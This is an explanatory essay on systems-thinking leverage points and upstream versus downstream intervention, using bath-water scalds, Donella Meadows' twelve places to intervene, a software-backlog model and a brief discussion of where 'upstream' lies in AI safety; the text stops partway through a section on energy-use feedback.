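# Leverage points and the upstream/downstream distinction in systems thinking, public health and AI safety

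## Two ways of asking where to intervene

A leverage point is a place in a system where a small change produces a large change in the system's behaviour. The term comes from systems thinking, which studies how connected parts produce patterns over time. Its best-known treatment is an essay in which the American environmental scientist Donella Meadows ranked twelve kinds of place to intervene. People in public health discuss a similar concern using the terms "upstream" and "downstream". Downstream work helps people who are already in trouble, and upstream work deals with what put them there. McKinlay (1975), in *A Case For Refocusing Upstream*, introduced these terms to the field with a story about a doctor pulling drowning people out of a river. Writers on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, have borrowed both sets of terms but disagree about which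 part of AI counts as upstream.

### A bath that is too hot

About 2,000 small children a year went to emergency departments in the UK with bath-water scalds, and hospitals admitted 500, according to *Randomised controlled trial of thermostatic mixer valves* (Kendrick, Stewart and colleagues, 2008). Usually the child climbs or falls into the water while nobody is watching. Water at 60 °C gives an adult a second-degree burn in three seconds, and a child even sooner. In a survey of 165 homes in Wakefield, in the north of England, hot bath taps averaged 60.4 °C, whereas infants' baths are typically between 32 and 41 °C.

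This problem can be tackled at many points. Surgeons can graft skin. Parents can supervise the bath and test the water. A plumber can fit a thermostatic mixer valve, which mixes hot and cold water in the pipes to keep it at a fixed temperature. The household can turn down the thermostat on the water heater, the manufacturer can ship the heater with a lower setting, and a legislature can require the manufacturer to do so. One could also reasonably argue for acting further back, on housing or poverty, because children in the most deprived wards go into hospital with burns and scalds at three times the rate of children in the least deprived.

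Advising parents to test their tap water has worked poorly. Kendrick and colleagues describe a scheme in which paediatricians counselled families and handed out free thermometers, but fewer than half the families tested their water. A media campaign gave away 140,000 thermometers, but testing did not increase. Washington State instead passed a law in 1983 requiring manufacturers to set new water heaters at 49 °C. Over the next five years, the share of homes with tap water above 54 °C fell from 80% to 23%. Hospital admissions were also lower in 1979–1988 than earlier in the 1970s, but the later period starts four years before the law, so the law cannot explain the whole drop.

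Acting earlier does not always work better. Queensland required tempering valves in new homes and those undergoing major renovation, and an evaluation found hotter water and more scalds afterwards. New York City ordered a 49 °C limit for apartment buildings built or renovated after 1997, but *Still too hot* (Shields, McDonald and colleagues, 2013) reports that an evaluation found no effect on the number of scalds. The rule exempted older homes, which explains the result, since *Preventable Burns from Domestic Tap Water* (Prokopenko, Reed and colleagues, 2022) notes that all the later scalds happened in those homes.

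The mixer valve has a practical advantage because it leaves the water in the tank hot. Storing water at 60 °C or more stops *Legionella*, a bacterium that causes a dangerous pneumonia, from growing in it. Turning the heater down therefore reduces the risk of scalding but may raise the risk of infection. In a trial in Glasgow, families with a valve had bath water up to 11 °C cooler than families without one, according to the University of Nottingham's *Thermostatic mixer valves could significantly reduce the risk of scalding in children* (2011). But valves can fail. In a 1993 American pilot project, 19 of 20 anti-scald devices had to be removed within nine months because sediment had clogged them.

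### Stocks, flows and feedback

Meadows also uses a bathtub to explain systems. A system is a set of parts whose connections produce behaviour that the parts would not produce separately. The analyst has to decide which parts to include, and the line between those parts and their surroundings is the system boundary.

Leave temperature aside for a moment and consider only the amount of water in the tub. That amount is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. The tap and the drain are flows, the rates at which the stock fills and empties. The arithmetic is simple:

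change in the stock per minute = inflow − outflow

If the tap delivers 12 litres a minute and the drain removes 8, the tub gains 4 litres a minute. If the tap delivers only 10, the water still rises, but half as fast. The stock of water shrinks only when the inflow is less than the outflow.

Now suppose that a bather wants 150 litres. That is the goal. The bather watches the level, compares it with the goal and closes the tap as the gap shrinks. This is a balancing loop, feedback that pushes a stock back towards a goal. (Meadows calls it a negative feedback loop, and "negative" implies no criticism.) With the drain shut, one can write the bather's behaviour as

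inflow = *k* × (goal − level)

where *k* is a system parameter, a number that sets how strongly a flow responds. Let *k* be 0.1 per minute. The empty tub then receives 15 litres a minute. At 100 litres it receives 5, and the flow dwindles to almost nothing as the level nears 150. Doubling *k* fills the tub faster but leaves the final level at 150 litres. Changing the goal to 100 litres changes where the water ends up. Each change alters a single number, and yet only one of them affects the final level. Meadows' ranking is an attempt to say in general which kinds of change resemble the new goal and which resemble the new *k*.

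Delays can make a feedback loop overshoot its goal. A delay is the time between an action and its effect, or between the effect and someone noticing it. Suppose a bath's hot water takes a minute to travel from a heater in the basement. The bather feels cold water and opens the hot tap. The water is still cold, so the bather opens the tap further. A minute later the extra heat arrives, the bather turns the tap sharply back, and the temperature swings past the goal in the other direction. The harder the bather reacts, the larger the swings become. Without the delay, the same person with the same goal would have settled on a comfortable temperature.

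In a reinforcing loop, which Meadows calls a positive feedback loop, more of something produces still more of it. The version of her essay published in Solutions magazine uses a bank account as an example. The balance is a stock, interest is an inflow, and a larger balance earns more interest. At 5% a year, £100 earns £5 in the first year and £5.25 in the second, because the first year's interest also earns interest. Meadows then asks the reader to imagine connecting the account to a thousand others, letting the bank make loans against them, and connecting a thousand such banks. Each piece is still a stock with flows, but intuition is no longer much help in understanding the whole, which is why she thinks people often miss leverage points.

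These ideas explain some of the trouble with hot water. New York's rule changed the flow of new and renovated apartments, while the number of scalds depended on the stock of all apartments. If builders replace or renovate 2% of a city's apartments each year, the rule covers about a tenth of them after five years.

A balancing loop may also explain what Shields and colleagues found in Baltimore. American manufacturers had agreed in 1988 to set new water heaters at 49 °C. In 2011 the researchers measured the water in 975 homes, and in 41% of them it was hotter than that, although nearly all the heaters dated from after the agreement. Water was more often too hot where the heater was small for the number of people in the home. The researchers guess that residents turn the heater up to get enough hot water for everybody's shower, which is plausible because hotter water goes further once it mixes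 with cold. If so, the residents undo the factory setting to meet a goal of their own. Homes with electric heaters, which only a licensed professional can adjust, had safe water more often (85%, against 55% of homes with gas), which fits this guess. It is still a guess, because nobody had checked whether manufacturers kept to their agreement, and the researchers did not know who had set the heaters. But an analyst who draws the system boundary around the heater and the tap will not consider it, because that boundary leaves out the residents.

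### What each tradition asks

Meadows asks what kind of change to make to a system, while people in public health ask how early to act in the chain of events that leads to a harm.

Public health writers call a cause proximal when it lies close to the outcome in a chain of causes, and distal when it lies further back. They often call proximal causes "downstream" and distal causes "upstream". In *The Proximal/Distal Paradigm*, Frakt gives the example of income as a distal factor, which affects where people live and work, and those things affect their health directly.

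The two questions can have different answers for the same measure, so showing that a measure is upstream does not show that it has leverage. A factory setting of 49 °C is far upstream of the scalded child, since somebody chooses it before the family buys the heater. But the setting is a number, and Meadows puts numbers at the bottom of her list. The law that requires the setting is a rule, which she ranks a good deal higher, so the measure's rank depends on whether one is judging the law or the setting. A mixer valve next to the tub is about as far downstream as a measure can be, but it adds a balancing loop that corrects the temperature however the residents have adjusted the heater, and Meadows ranks work on such loops above work on numbers.

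### From an AI model to a harm

An AI model here means a program whose responses depend on a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer sets through training. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) mentions the possibility of adapting a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, to plan voyages for autonomous ships. An imaginary accident with such a planner can show the steps.

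1. A developer chooses data and an objective. The data might be a great mass of text. The objective is the score that training will try to improve, which for a language model is at first usually how well it predicts the next piece of text.
2. Training adjusts the weights again and again so that the score improves. This produces a general model with no particular connection to ships.
3. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material. The developer uses it to make the model follow instructions and refuse some requests. Another company may then fine-tune the model once more, on charts and records of past voyages.
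4. At release, the developer decides who gets the model and in what form. If customers reach it through the developer's own service, the developer can monitor them and cut them off. If they can download the weights, it mostly can't.
5. A deployer, meaning a company that builds the model into a product, makes the voyage planner. It chooses which weather data to connect and whether a human has to approve each route.
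6. A user at a shipping firm enters a destination and a tight deadline.
7. The planner picks a route over a shoal and the ship runs aground. The cost falls on other people, such as a fishing town with oil on its beaches, who never had anything to do with the software.

Real cases are less orderly. McDermid and colleagues point out that users can adapt a model after its release, and that some people download a general model and use it directly, so there is no separate deployer. The path also loops back, because developers test their models, partly by paying experts to attack them, and retrain them when the results are bad. This is a balancing loop with safe behaviour as its goal.

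The measures people propose along this path are either model-level or deployment-level interventions. A model-level intervention changes the model itself, mainly through its data, objective or fine-tuning. A deployment-level intervention applies where people use the model, for example by limiting access, monitoring use or requiring an officer to approve every route.

The list leaves out why anyone trained the model. The company that trained it had managers who set its budget and deadlines. Investors paid for the chips and data centres and expect a return. Competitors were working on their own models, and the shipping firm wanted to save fuel. Copyright law affects what data the developer may use, and liability law affects who pays for the damage to the beaches. Regulators are responsible for different areas; McDermid and colleagues note that in the UK, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency would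 be responsible for the use of AI in commercial shipping. After international summits on AI safety in the UK and Korea, 16 large developers also voluntarily agreed to publish frameworks for managing the risks of their models. People who take a sociotechnical approach study the model and these organisations, people and rules as one system.

### Two meanings of "upstream" in AI

Some writers, including McDermid and colleagues, use "upstream" to mean the training stage. Their "upstream safety" covers how developers build a model's general capabilities and what safeguards they add, while "downstream safety" means judging a particular product in the place where people use it. They illustrate the downstream side with a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot needs a limit on the force it applies to frail residents. In a factory, the most important safeguard may well be a way for maintenance staff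 to switch off its autonomy before they come near. They want each kind of work to inform the other, and their labels do not rank the two.

Others use "upstream" to mean the institutions, incentives and laws that shape training by determining which models companies build and for what purposes. This is closer to McKinlay's use of the word, which he applied to political and economic forces, particularly corporations that profit from unhealthy products.

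Both groups could accept the seven steps above and the description of what surrounds them. After the shipwreck, someone using the first meaning would ask what in the data or the objective left the model unable to recognise a shoal. Someone using the second would ask why the developer released it in that state, and why nobody with authority over shipping had stopped the sale. Training is upstream of the voyage planner and downstream of the investors, just as the factory setting on a water heater is upstream of the family and downstream of the legislature. Defining "upstream" would therefore settle part of the dispute. The rest is a causal question about how much harm better training would prevent if the incentives around it stayed the same, and whether better incentives would affect the training.

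## Meadows' twelve places to intervene in a system

### From a flip chart to a list of twelve

Donella Meadows (1941–2001) taught environmental studies at Dartmouth College and directed the Sustainability Institute in Vermont, according to Grist's *Articles by Donella Meadows*. She trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded system dynamics, a method of modelling stocks, flows and feedback loops on a computer. Her list grew out of a story Forrester liked to tell. He said he had often analysed a company, found its leverage point, and then discovered that everyone there was already pushing on it in the wrong direction.

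Forrester's *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971) was harsher than the later story, in which the managers at least know where to push. Forrester wrote that social systems have a few sensitive points where one can change their behaviour, that these points are not where most people expect, and that someone who finds one will probably still push it the wrong way.

Forrester's example was cheap housing in the poor parts of American cities. In his computer model, cheap housing attracts people with low incomes, who keep arriving until they outnumber the jobs. Living standards then fall until nobody else wants to move in. The old houses also occupy land that employers could have built on. Building more cheap housing therefore makes the area poorer, and people respond by demanding still more of it. Forrester concluded that such a city needs less cheap housing. Housing is a leverage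 point in this model, but a well-meaning city council would push it the wrong way. (Whether to believe the model is another matter. Forrester himself wrote that a model is only as good as the expertise behind it.)

He found the same pattern in a model of the world he built for the Club of Rome, a private group worried about population, resources and pollution. In one run he raised the rate of capital accumulation by 20% from 1970, and the additional industry caused a pollution crisis. In another he cut that rate by 40% and also cut births, pollution and food production, and the population levelled off while the quality of life rose by about half. Meadows concluded that world leaders are right to focus on growth but push it in the wrong direction.

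Meadows came up with the list in a meeting about the new global trade regime: the North American Free Trade Agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and the World Trade Organization. She thought people were inventing a huge new system without the slightest idea how it would behave, and that the controls they proposed, small adjustments to parameters and weak balancing loops, were "PUNY". She went to the flip chart and wrote down nine places to intervene. One person at the meeting called the list brilliant, and another seemed puzzled by it.

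Her explanation became *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), an article in the magazine Whole Earth. Nonprofit Quarterly reprinted the article in 2015. In 1999 she published a longer report that lists twelve places to intervene. The same twelve appear in *Leverage Points*, the sixth chapter of her posthumous book *Thinking in Systems*.

| Rank | Place to intervene | Position in the 1997 article |
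|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers, such as taxes, subsidies and standards | 9 |
| 11 | Buffers: the size of stabilising stocks relative to their flows | part of 8 |
| 10 | The physical structure of stocks and flows | 8 |
| 9 | Delays, relative to how fast the system changes | part of 9 |
| 8 | The strength of balancing loops | 7 |
| 7 | The gain of reinforcing loops | 6 |
| 6 | Information flows | 5 |
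| 5 | Rules | 4 |
| 4 | Self-organisation | 3 |
| 3 | Goals | 2 |
| 2 | Paradigms | 1 |
| 1 | Transcending paradigms | 0 |

Meadows kept the original nine places in the same order. In 1997 she had discussed buffers as a possible exception under stocks and flows, and delays as the most common kind of critical number. In 1999 she gave each its own place. Delays rose the most, from part of the weakest item to a position above buffers and physical structure. The 1997 article also included transcending paradigms, as an item 0 that she added with an apology. The nine places that the 1999 report gives for the flip chart differ from the nine in the article. The flip-chart list ranks material flows above both kinds of feedback loop and has power over the rules in place of self-organisation.

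Later researchers have grouped the twelve places to make them easier to keep in mind. *A leverage points perspective on sustainability* (Fischer and Riechers, 2019) divides them into four groups: parameters, feedbacks, the system's design and its intent. A similar division works for going through the list, except that delays belong with the physical parts, given Meadows' reason for ranking them where she does.

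### Numbers and physical parts (12 to 9)

Meadows ranks numbers last. These are the settings of a system, such as a tax rate, a minimum wage, or the amount of timber that loggers may cut in a year. In a bathtub, they determine how far and how fast the tap turns. Her example is the American national debt, which she pictures as a hole that spending deepens and tax income fills in. Congress and the president spend most of their time arguing about numbers that raise or lower spending and taxes. She writes that the hole keeps getting deeper whichever party is in charge, only at a different rate.

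Meadows ranks numbers last because they rarely change a system's pattern of behaviour over time. Adjusting them seldom gets a stagnant economy moving or steadies one that swings wildly. She accepts that numbers matter in the short term and to whoever is "standing directly in the flow", such as a worker on the minimum wage, but she objects that perhaps 99% of people's attention goes to them. Some of her examples set a high bar for success, though. She faults air pollution standards because, after decades, they have left the air in Los Angeles less dirty but still not clean, which plenty of people who live there would call a success.

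A buffer is a stock that is large compared with its flows, which makes it stable. Meadows compares a lake with a river. If a storm delivers an extra 10,000 cubic metres of water, a lake that holds a million cubic metres gains 1%, but a stretch of river that holds 20,000 gains 50% and floods. A household's savings and a shop's inventory work the same way. Too large a buffer makes a system slow to respond and can be expensive, which is why manufacturers moved to just-in-time inventories and accepted occasional shortages.

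Enlarging a buffer can make a system much more stable, but Meadows ranks buffers eleventh because most are physical and hard to change. For example, soils in the eastern United States contain too little calcium to neutralise acid rain, and people can do little to change that. Similarly, a dam's design fixes how much water it can hold.

She gives much the same reason for the tenth place, the physical arrangement of stocks and flows. Hungary's planners laid out its roads so that traffic crossing the country had to go through the middle of Budapest. The layout contributed to air pollution and traffic jams that speed limits and traffic lights can't easily fix, and rebuilding the roads is slow and expensive. Some structures can't be rebuilt at all. The American baby boom filled the elementary schools, then the high schools, then the job market. The children would predictably grow older, and the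 country could only prepare for them. Meadows therefore places the leverage in designing the structure properly at the start. Once it exists, people can learn where its bottlenecks are and avoid straining it.

Delays come ninth. Meadows once had a shower in an old London hotel that alternated between scalding and freezing, much like the earlier example of the bather whose hot water has to travel from a basement. The same pattern occurs over decades with power stations, which take several years to build and then last about thirty. When electricity runs short, companies order new stations, but the shortage continues during construction, so they may order too many. The stations then open together, perhaps after demand has changed. Meadows says almost every electricity industry in the world swings between too much capacity and too little.

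Whether a delay is long depends on how quickly the stock changes. A one-minute delay that would ruin a shower hardly matters when warming a swimming pool. Shortening a delay doesn't always help, because people who get information very quickly may overreact to it. Meadows thought the push to speed up financial markets was "asking for wild gyrations". If damage to a system becomes permanent past a certain point, a long delay can let the system pass that point before anyone responds.

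All this suggests a much higher rank than ninth, which Meadows says she would have given delays if they were easier to change. But some delays, such as the time a forest takes to grow, are largely fixed. It is usually easier to slow down whatever the delayed response has to keep up with. For this reason, she prefers slower economic growth to faster technological development in Forrester's world model. Factories and boilers can only be replaced so fast, and slower growth gives the replacements time to catch up.

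### Feedback loops (8 and 7)

The eighth place on Meadows' list is the strength of a balancing loop relative to the disturbance it has to correct. Here the list moves from physical parts to information and control, where she thinks there is more leverage. A balancing loop needs a goal, a way of noticing departures from the goal and a way of correcting them. In a heated room, these are the thermostat's setting, the thermostat and the furnace. The thermostat and furnace can keep the room warm on a cold day, but not if someone opens all the windows.

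In the earlier bathtub example, the bather wanted 150 litres, and the inflow was *k*, at 0.1 per minute, times the gap between that goal and the level. While the drain was shut, *k* affected only how fast the tub filled. If the drain leaks 5 litres a minute, the level settles where the inflow equals the leak, so 0.1 × (150 − level) = 5, which gives 100 litres. If the leak grows to 10 litres a minute, the level drops to 50. To get it back to 100, the bather has to respond twice as strongly, with a *k* of 0.2. A balancing loop that used to be strong enough can therefore fail without anything in the loop changing. In Meadows' example, traditional controls protected fish until boats acquired sonar and drift nets, which let a few crews catch the last of them.

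A balancing loop's strength depends on its speed and accuracy as well as the force of its response. That is why Meadows lists whistleblower protection and freedom-of-information laws, as well as pollution taxes, among the ways to strengthen one. Markets are balancing loops too, with prices as the signal, and she objects to subsidies and misleading advertising because they distort that signal. She also warns against removing a loop just because it is rarely used. The emergency cooling in a nuclear power station sits idle for years, so a manager who scrapped it would save money and notice no difference until it was needed.

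The seventh place on Meadows' list is the gain of a reinforcing loop, which is how much more each round produces than the last. Flu spreads through such a loop. If every patient infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If every patient infects 1.5 others on average, it leads to about 58. Reducing transmission per patient by a quarter therefore reduces new cases in that round by about 94%. A balancing loop eventually stops any such growth, because the disease runs out of people to infect or people start taking precautions. Meadows would rather reduce the gain early than wait for that.

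Meadows ranks reducing the gain of a reinforcing loop above strengthening a balancing one because slower growth gives all the balancing loops time to work. Similarly, a driver who is going too fast does better to slow down than to ask for more responsive brakes. She applies the same reasoning to inequality, where wealth produces more wealth through interest, inheritance, good schools and influence over tax law, and antipoverty programmes are weak balancing loops. She thinks it would be much more effective to weaken the reinforcing loops through progressive income taxes, inheritance taxes and good public schools.

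### Information, rules and self-organisation (6 to 4)

Changing an information flow means changing who has access to information. Meadows' favourite example is a Dutch housing development where some homes had the electricity meter in the basement and others, otherwise the same, had it in the front hall. Families who could see the meter used 30% less electricity. In 1997 she introduced this example with "the story goes" and gave little other support for it. She also describes a 1986 US law that required factories to report their hazardous air emissions publicly, but didn't ban or fine the emissions. She writes that emissions had fallen by 40% by 1990, and that one company had cut its own by 90% to get off a list of the ten worst polluters.

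Information ranks sixth because it can create a loop where none existed, as it did when the residents began to get feedback on their electricity use during the day. Strengthening a loop, the eighth place, requires a loop that already exists. Adding information is also usually cheaper than rebuilding anything physical.

But the right information has to reach the right people in a compelling form. Fishing fleets already know the price of fish, which rises as fish become scarce. This makes it more profitable to catch the last few, creating a reinforcing loop towards collapse. They lack feedback from the number of fish to the decision to invest in another boat. Similarly, telling everyone who pumps from an aquifer that the water is running low could start a race to pump it out first. Meadows would charge a price for the water that rises steeply once people pump faster than rain refills the aquifer.

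Rules, in fifth place, set what people in a system may do and the consequences of breaking them. Constitutions are the strongest social rules, followed by laws, punishments, incentives and informal agreements. Meadows used to ask her students to imagine a college where students graded the professors, where there were no degrees and people left when they had learned what they came for, or where professors got tenure for solving real problems instead of publishing papers. Such rules would change how almost everyone behaved, even if the buildings and the people stayed the same.

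This is why she ranks rules above information and calls power over the rules "real power". Lobbyists gather when Congress writes laws, and the Supreme Court has more power than Congress because it interprets the rules for making rules. It also explains her alarm at the trade meeting. As she saw it, corporations had designed the rules of the new system for their own benefit. They held most of the meetings in private, so the rest of society had no feedback, and countries would compete to weaken their environmental and social protections to attract investment.

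Self-organisation, in fourth place, is a system's ability to change its own structure. In living things this is evolution, and in economies technical advance or social revolution. Meadows says self-organisation requires a varied stock of raw material and a way of testing new combinations. In biology the raw material is DNA, mutation supplies some of the variety, and organisms that can't cope with their surroundings die before they reproduce. In technology the raw material is accumulated scientific knowledge, people supply the ideas, and markets or governments select among them.

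Meadows gives self-organisation this rank because a system that can reorganise itself can add or remove anything lower on the list, including loops and rules. It can also survive unforeseen changes, as the immune system does when it responds to an infection it has not encountered before. Intervening here means protecting variety and experiment, for example by saving species, cultures or scientific journals. Meadows expected this to be unpopular because people who encourage variety give up some control.

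### Goals and paradigms (3 to 1)

The desire for control is also why she ranks goals above self-organisation. If a system's goal is to bring more and more of the world under one central authority, she writes, then everything lower on the list will change to serve that goal, including the system's capacity to reorganise itself.

The goals Meadows has in mind are mainly those of the whole system. Changing a thermostat's goal is an effective way to warm a room, but it changes little else. Even people inside a larger system can find its goal hard to see. Most corporations would say that they exist to make profits, which Meadows regards as a rule they must follow to stay in business. She thinks their goal is to grow and to bring customers, suppliers and regulators under their control. She notes that a cancer and every living population have the same goal. This goal does harm when no stronger balancing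 loop restrains it, so a society's goal of keeping markets competitive must prevail over each company's goal of eliminating its competitors.

Paradigms, second on Meadows' list, are the shared beliefs about how the world works that people in a society rarely state because everybody holds them. Her examples include the beliefs that growth is good and that a person can own land. She cites Forrester's claim that it doesn't matter how a country writes its tax law, because people share an idea of what is fair and will bring actual payments close to it through cheating, exemptions and constant attacks on the rules. If he is right, changing the tax law without changing that idea of fairness will have little effect on what people pay.

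Meadows ranks paradigms so high because she thinks everything else in a system, including its goals, comes from them. Egyptians built pyramids because they believed in an afterlife, and Americans build skyscrapers because they believe space in the middle of a city is enormously valuable. She takes her advice on changing a paradigm from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote about scientific revolutions. The advice is to keep pointing out the failures of the old paradigm, speak confidently from the new one and put people who share it in visible and powerful positions. She would spend no time on reactionaries and work with the many open-minded people in the middle.

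The power to transcend paradigms is at the top of the list, and it means holding all of them loosely, knowing that none is true. Meadows ranks it first because someone who can do this is free to choose whichever paradigm serves their purpose. This is more advice to the person intervening than a place in a system, and she offers less argument for it than for any other rank. She already held the view in January 1996, when she wrote in a letter, since published by the Donella Meadows Project, that the best single way to improve the world would be to teach everyone "the paradigm that there are paradigms". She had learned it from Kuhn and from years of building computer models.

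The letter also contains a reservation that she left out of the list. She had just attended a meeting where historians explained to environmental activists that "nature" is partly a cultural construction. She had told them the meeting was useless and later regretted it, but she still thought the activists would be fools to loosen their own beliefs while the loggers, bankers and economists on the other side held on to theirs. Even the highest place on the list therefore has a drawback for someone in a political fight.

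### Power and difficulty

Meadows gives two kinds of reasons for her ranking. She ranks buffers, physical structure and delays low mainly because they are hard to change, though she does not think their effects are small and calls the leverage in buffers "sometimes magical". She ranks the higher places mostly by how much they govern. Self-organisation can alter the loops and the rules, goals direct self-organisation, and paradigms produce the goals.

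If difficulty counted equally against every item, paradigms would have to rank lower on Meadows' list. She raises this objection herself and replies that changing a paradigm is not physical, expensive or even slow, since one person can come to see things differently in a millisecond. This is a real difference from a dam, which takes concrete and years of work however much everybody wants it. But most of the systems she discusses contain many people, and in *Leverage Points* she goes on to say that whole societies resist challenges to their paradigms harder than they resist anything else. A belief that will not change for fifty years is about as much use to a campaigner as a reservoir that cannot be enlarged.

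So the rank of paradigms makes most sense as a claim about how much would follow if people did change their minds. The ranks of the physical items depend more on circumstances. An engineer who has not yet poured the concrete can choose the dam's capacity fairly cheaply, and Meadows agrees that physical structure offers its leverage at this stage. Similarly, she says that altering a delay can have big effects if the system has one that people can alter. Anyone using the list therefore has to check whether her reason for a rank applies to their case.

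### When a low item matters

Her most important exception is that a number becomes a leverage point when it enters a range that sets off an item higher on the list. Suppose each flu patient infects 3 others on average, and better ventilation reduces that to 2.8. The epidemic still grows rapidly. But if each patient infects 1.1 others, the same reduction of 0.2 brings that down to 0.9, and the epidemic shrinks. Starting from 1,000 cases, the tenth round of infection would then have about 350 cases instead of about 2,600.

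Meadows gives birth rates and interest rates as examples because both set the gain of a reinforcing loop. The exception also explains how growth can be a leverage point in Forrester's world model, even though he only changed some numbers. The rate of capital accumulation is a parameter, but it governs a loop in which industry produces the means to build more industry. A goal can also be a number, as when the bather decides on 100 litres instead of 150. The exception also covers numbers that set the length of a delay.

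People could use this exception to defend almost any adjustment, and Meadows tries to keep it narrow. She says critical numbers are much rarer than people think, because evolution or good design keeps most systems well away from them. In the 1997 article, she describes raising the growth rate of capital in the world model until the economy began to oscillate and then became chaotic, so that even the tiniest further change mattered. This happened only at growth rates equivalent to doubling the economy within a year.

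Meadows treats replacing people much as she treats changing numbers. If a new hire has the same information, rules and goals as the person they replaced, the system will behave much as before. Electing Bill Clinton was different from electing the elder George Bush, she writes, "but not all that different", because both worked within the same political system.

The exception is a person at the top who can change the goal of the whole system. Meadows had seen this only occasionally, in organisations that she says range "from Dartmouth College to Nazi Germany". Her main example is Ronald Reagan, who repeatedly said that the goal was to get government off people's backs, and who in her view changed public discourse in America and beyond. She admits that larger changes, including the growing power of corporations over government, made this possible, so it is hard to say how much of the change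 was Reagan's doing. The exception also helps reconcile the low rank she gives to replacing people with Kuhn's advice to put holders of a new paradigm into powerful positions, because such people matter if they can bring new goals with them.

Meadows treated technology similarly. She refused to argue about whether genetic engineering was good or bad, because she thought the effect of any technology "depends on who is wielding it, with what goal". She would say only that if corporations used genetic engineering to make marketable products, that goal would give evolution a direction different from anything the planet had seen. The effect of a technology may depend less on goals than she suggested. In her own fishing example, sonar and drift nets made the old controls ineffective, although the crews' goal was still to catch fish.

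People also can't infer from a leverage point's high rank which way to push it. Forrester's model city was sensitive to the amount of low-income housing whether the council built more or less of it, and a leader can change a whole country's goal for the worse, as in Meadows' example of Nazi Germany.

Meadows called the list tentative and its order "slithery", and said that every item has exceptions that can move it up or down. She offered it as an invitation to think more broadly about changing systems, not as a recipe. She also warned that the higher the leverage point, the more the system will resist changing it. She had recently met such resistance when she published the first version. At the start of 1996, she and some colleagues met pollsters and advertising people in Santa Barbara to plan a campaign for Americans to consume less, which meant challenging the belief that growth is good.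 According to her letter, the advertising and political people were taken aback. They saw no great public demand for owning less, disliked the proposed name, "Enough!", and did not like talking directly about consumption, because the word sounded too much like tuberculosis.

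## What leverage measures and whether the ranking holds

Whether Meadows' order is right depends partly on what she meant by leverage. Somebody who calls an intervention "high leverage" may mean that it has a large effect, that it has a large effect for the effort it takes, that it is easy to carry out, or that its effect lasts. An intervention can have some of these properties without the others. Rerouting Hungary's roads around Budapest would have a large and lasting effect on traffic, but it would be slow and expensive. Advising parents to test their bath water is easy, but it achieved very little in the schemes described earlier.

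Meadows' definition of leverage, in which a small change produces a large one, is closest to effect per unit of effort, but her ranking also reflects how easy a change is and how much else it governs. Among later works, *Earth stewardship* describes leverage points as differing in both feasibility and potential impact. *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation* also considers how long a change lasts, and argues that changing a system's goals or structure can transform it by removing the pressure to return to how it worked before.

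Economists have a measure that makes "small change, large effect" more precise. It is called elasticity, and applied here it gives

leverage = percentage change in the outcome ÷ percentage change in the lever

If a 10% rise in the price of electricity makes people use 2% less, the elasticity is −0.2. The minus sign means that price and use move in opposite directions. Percentages make it possible to compare levers that come in different units, such as a price and a number of staff. Bramson (2008), in *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence*, similarly wants measures of tipping points that don't depend on a system's size, so that researchers can compare different systems.

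An elasticity leaves out cost, and changing one lever by 1% may cost more than changing another by 10%. It also holds only near the starting point. In the earlier flu example, the same small improvement in ventilation barely slowed one epidemic and ended another, because the second was close to the threshold between growing and shrinking. Measuring the outcome at a different time can also reverse the order of two levers.

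### A growing backlog

Suppose a company maintains a piece of software with 333 known faults. Users report 100 new faults in the first month, and the number of new reports grows by 10% a month. Each month the staff fix 20% of the backlog. If H(t) is the backlog after t months, then

H(t+1) = 0.8 H(t) + 100(1.1)^t

After one month the backlog is 0.8 × 333 + 100, or about 366. After two months it is 0.8 × 366 + 110, or about 403. The 0.8 is the share of the backlog that the staff don't get to, and the last term is the month's new faults.

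The manager is considering three options. The first raises the fix rate by a quarter, from 20% to 25%. The second cuts the growth rate of new reports by a quarter, from 10% to 7.5% a month, perhaps through more careful testing. The third is a one-time effort that clears 100 extra faults at the start and leaves both rates unchanged.

| | Backlog at month 3 | Backlog at month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 443 | 3,283 |
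| Fix rate of 25% | 400 (10% lower) | 2,814 (14% lower) |
| Growth rate of 7.5% | 436 (2% lower) | 2,063 (37% lower) |
| 100 extra faults cleared at the start | 392 (12% lower) | 3,283 (almost no difference) |

At month 3, the fix rate has an elasticity of −0.39 and the growth rate only 0.07. By month 24, the fix rate's elasticity is −0.57 and the growth rate's is 1.5. The growth rate overtakes the fix rate in the eleventh month. The burst of work has a larger effect than either at month 3, but its effect fades because the staff would eventually have fixed most of those 100 faults without it.

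Raising the fix rate to 25% can never reduce this backlog by much more than 14%, because the backlog soon returns to growing at 10% a month from a lower level. A higher fix rate would lower that level further, but even if the staff fixed the whole backlog every month, new faults would still make it grow at 10%. Cutting the growth rate does nothing in the first month, when the same 100 faults arrive, but after that the gap between the backlog with the cut and without it keeps widening.

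The fix rate is the strength of a balancing loop, which ranks eighth on Meadows' list. If, for example, hurried repairs cause new faults, the growth rate could be the gain of a reinforcing loop, which ranks seventh. In that case, her order is right at two years but wrong at three months. A company that plans to replace the software in six months should raise the fix rate.

The amount of work differs too. Fixing 25% of the backlog each month means fixing 83 faults in the first month instead of 67, and about 704 in month 24, compared with 657 if nothing changes and 413 if growth is slower. The staff would have to keep expanding to maintain the 25% rate. The model doesn't include the resources needed for the more careful testing, which might be enormous.

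The ranking also depends on the system's other numbers. If new reports grew by only 1% a month, and the backlog started at the corresponding level of 476, raising the fix rate by a quarter would reduce the backlog at month 24 by 19%, while cutting the growth rate by a quarter would reduce it by 5%. Slowing growth would eventually reduce the backlog more, but only after more than seven years. The mathematical reason to favour slowing growth over correcting its results may therefore be irrelevant to somebody with a two-year budget.

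### The meter in the hall

Meadows supports most of her ranks with examples rather than calculations. Two of her examples of information flows include numbers that readers can compare with later research. The first is the 30% saving in electricity in Dutch homes with the meter in the front hall.

Field trials of energy feedback have found much smaller savings. The closest comparison is Britain's Energy Demand Research Project, in which four suppliers tried different kinds of feedback on more than 60,000 households. AECOM, the consultancy that analysed the results in 2011, found that smart meters with an in-home display reduced electricity use by about 3%. That is a tenth of the saving in Meadows' story, although a display of current use is, if anything, easier to read than an old meter in a hall.

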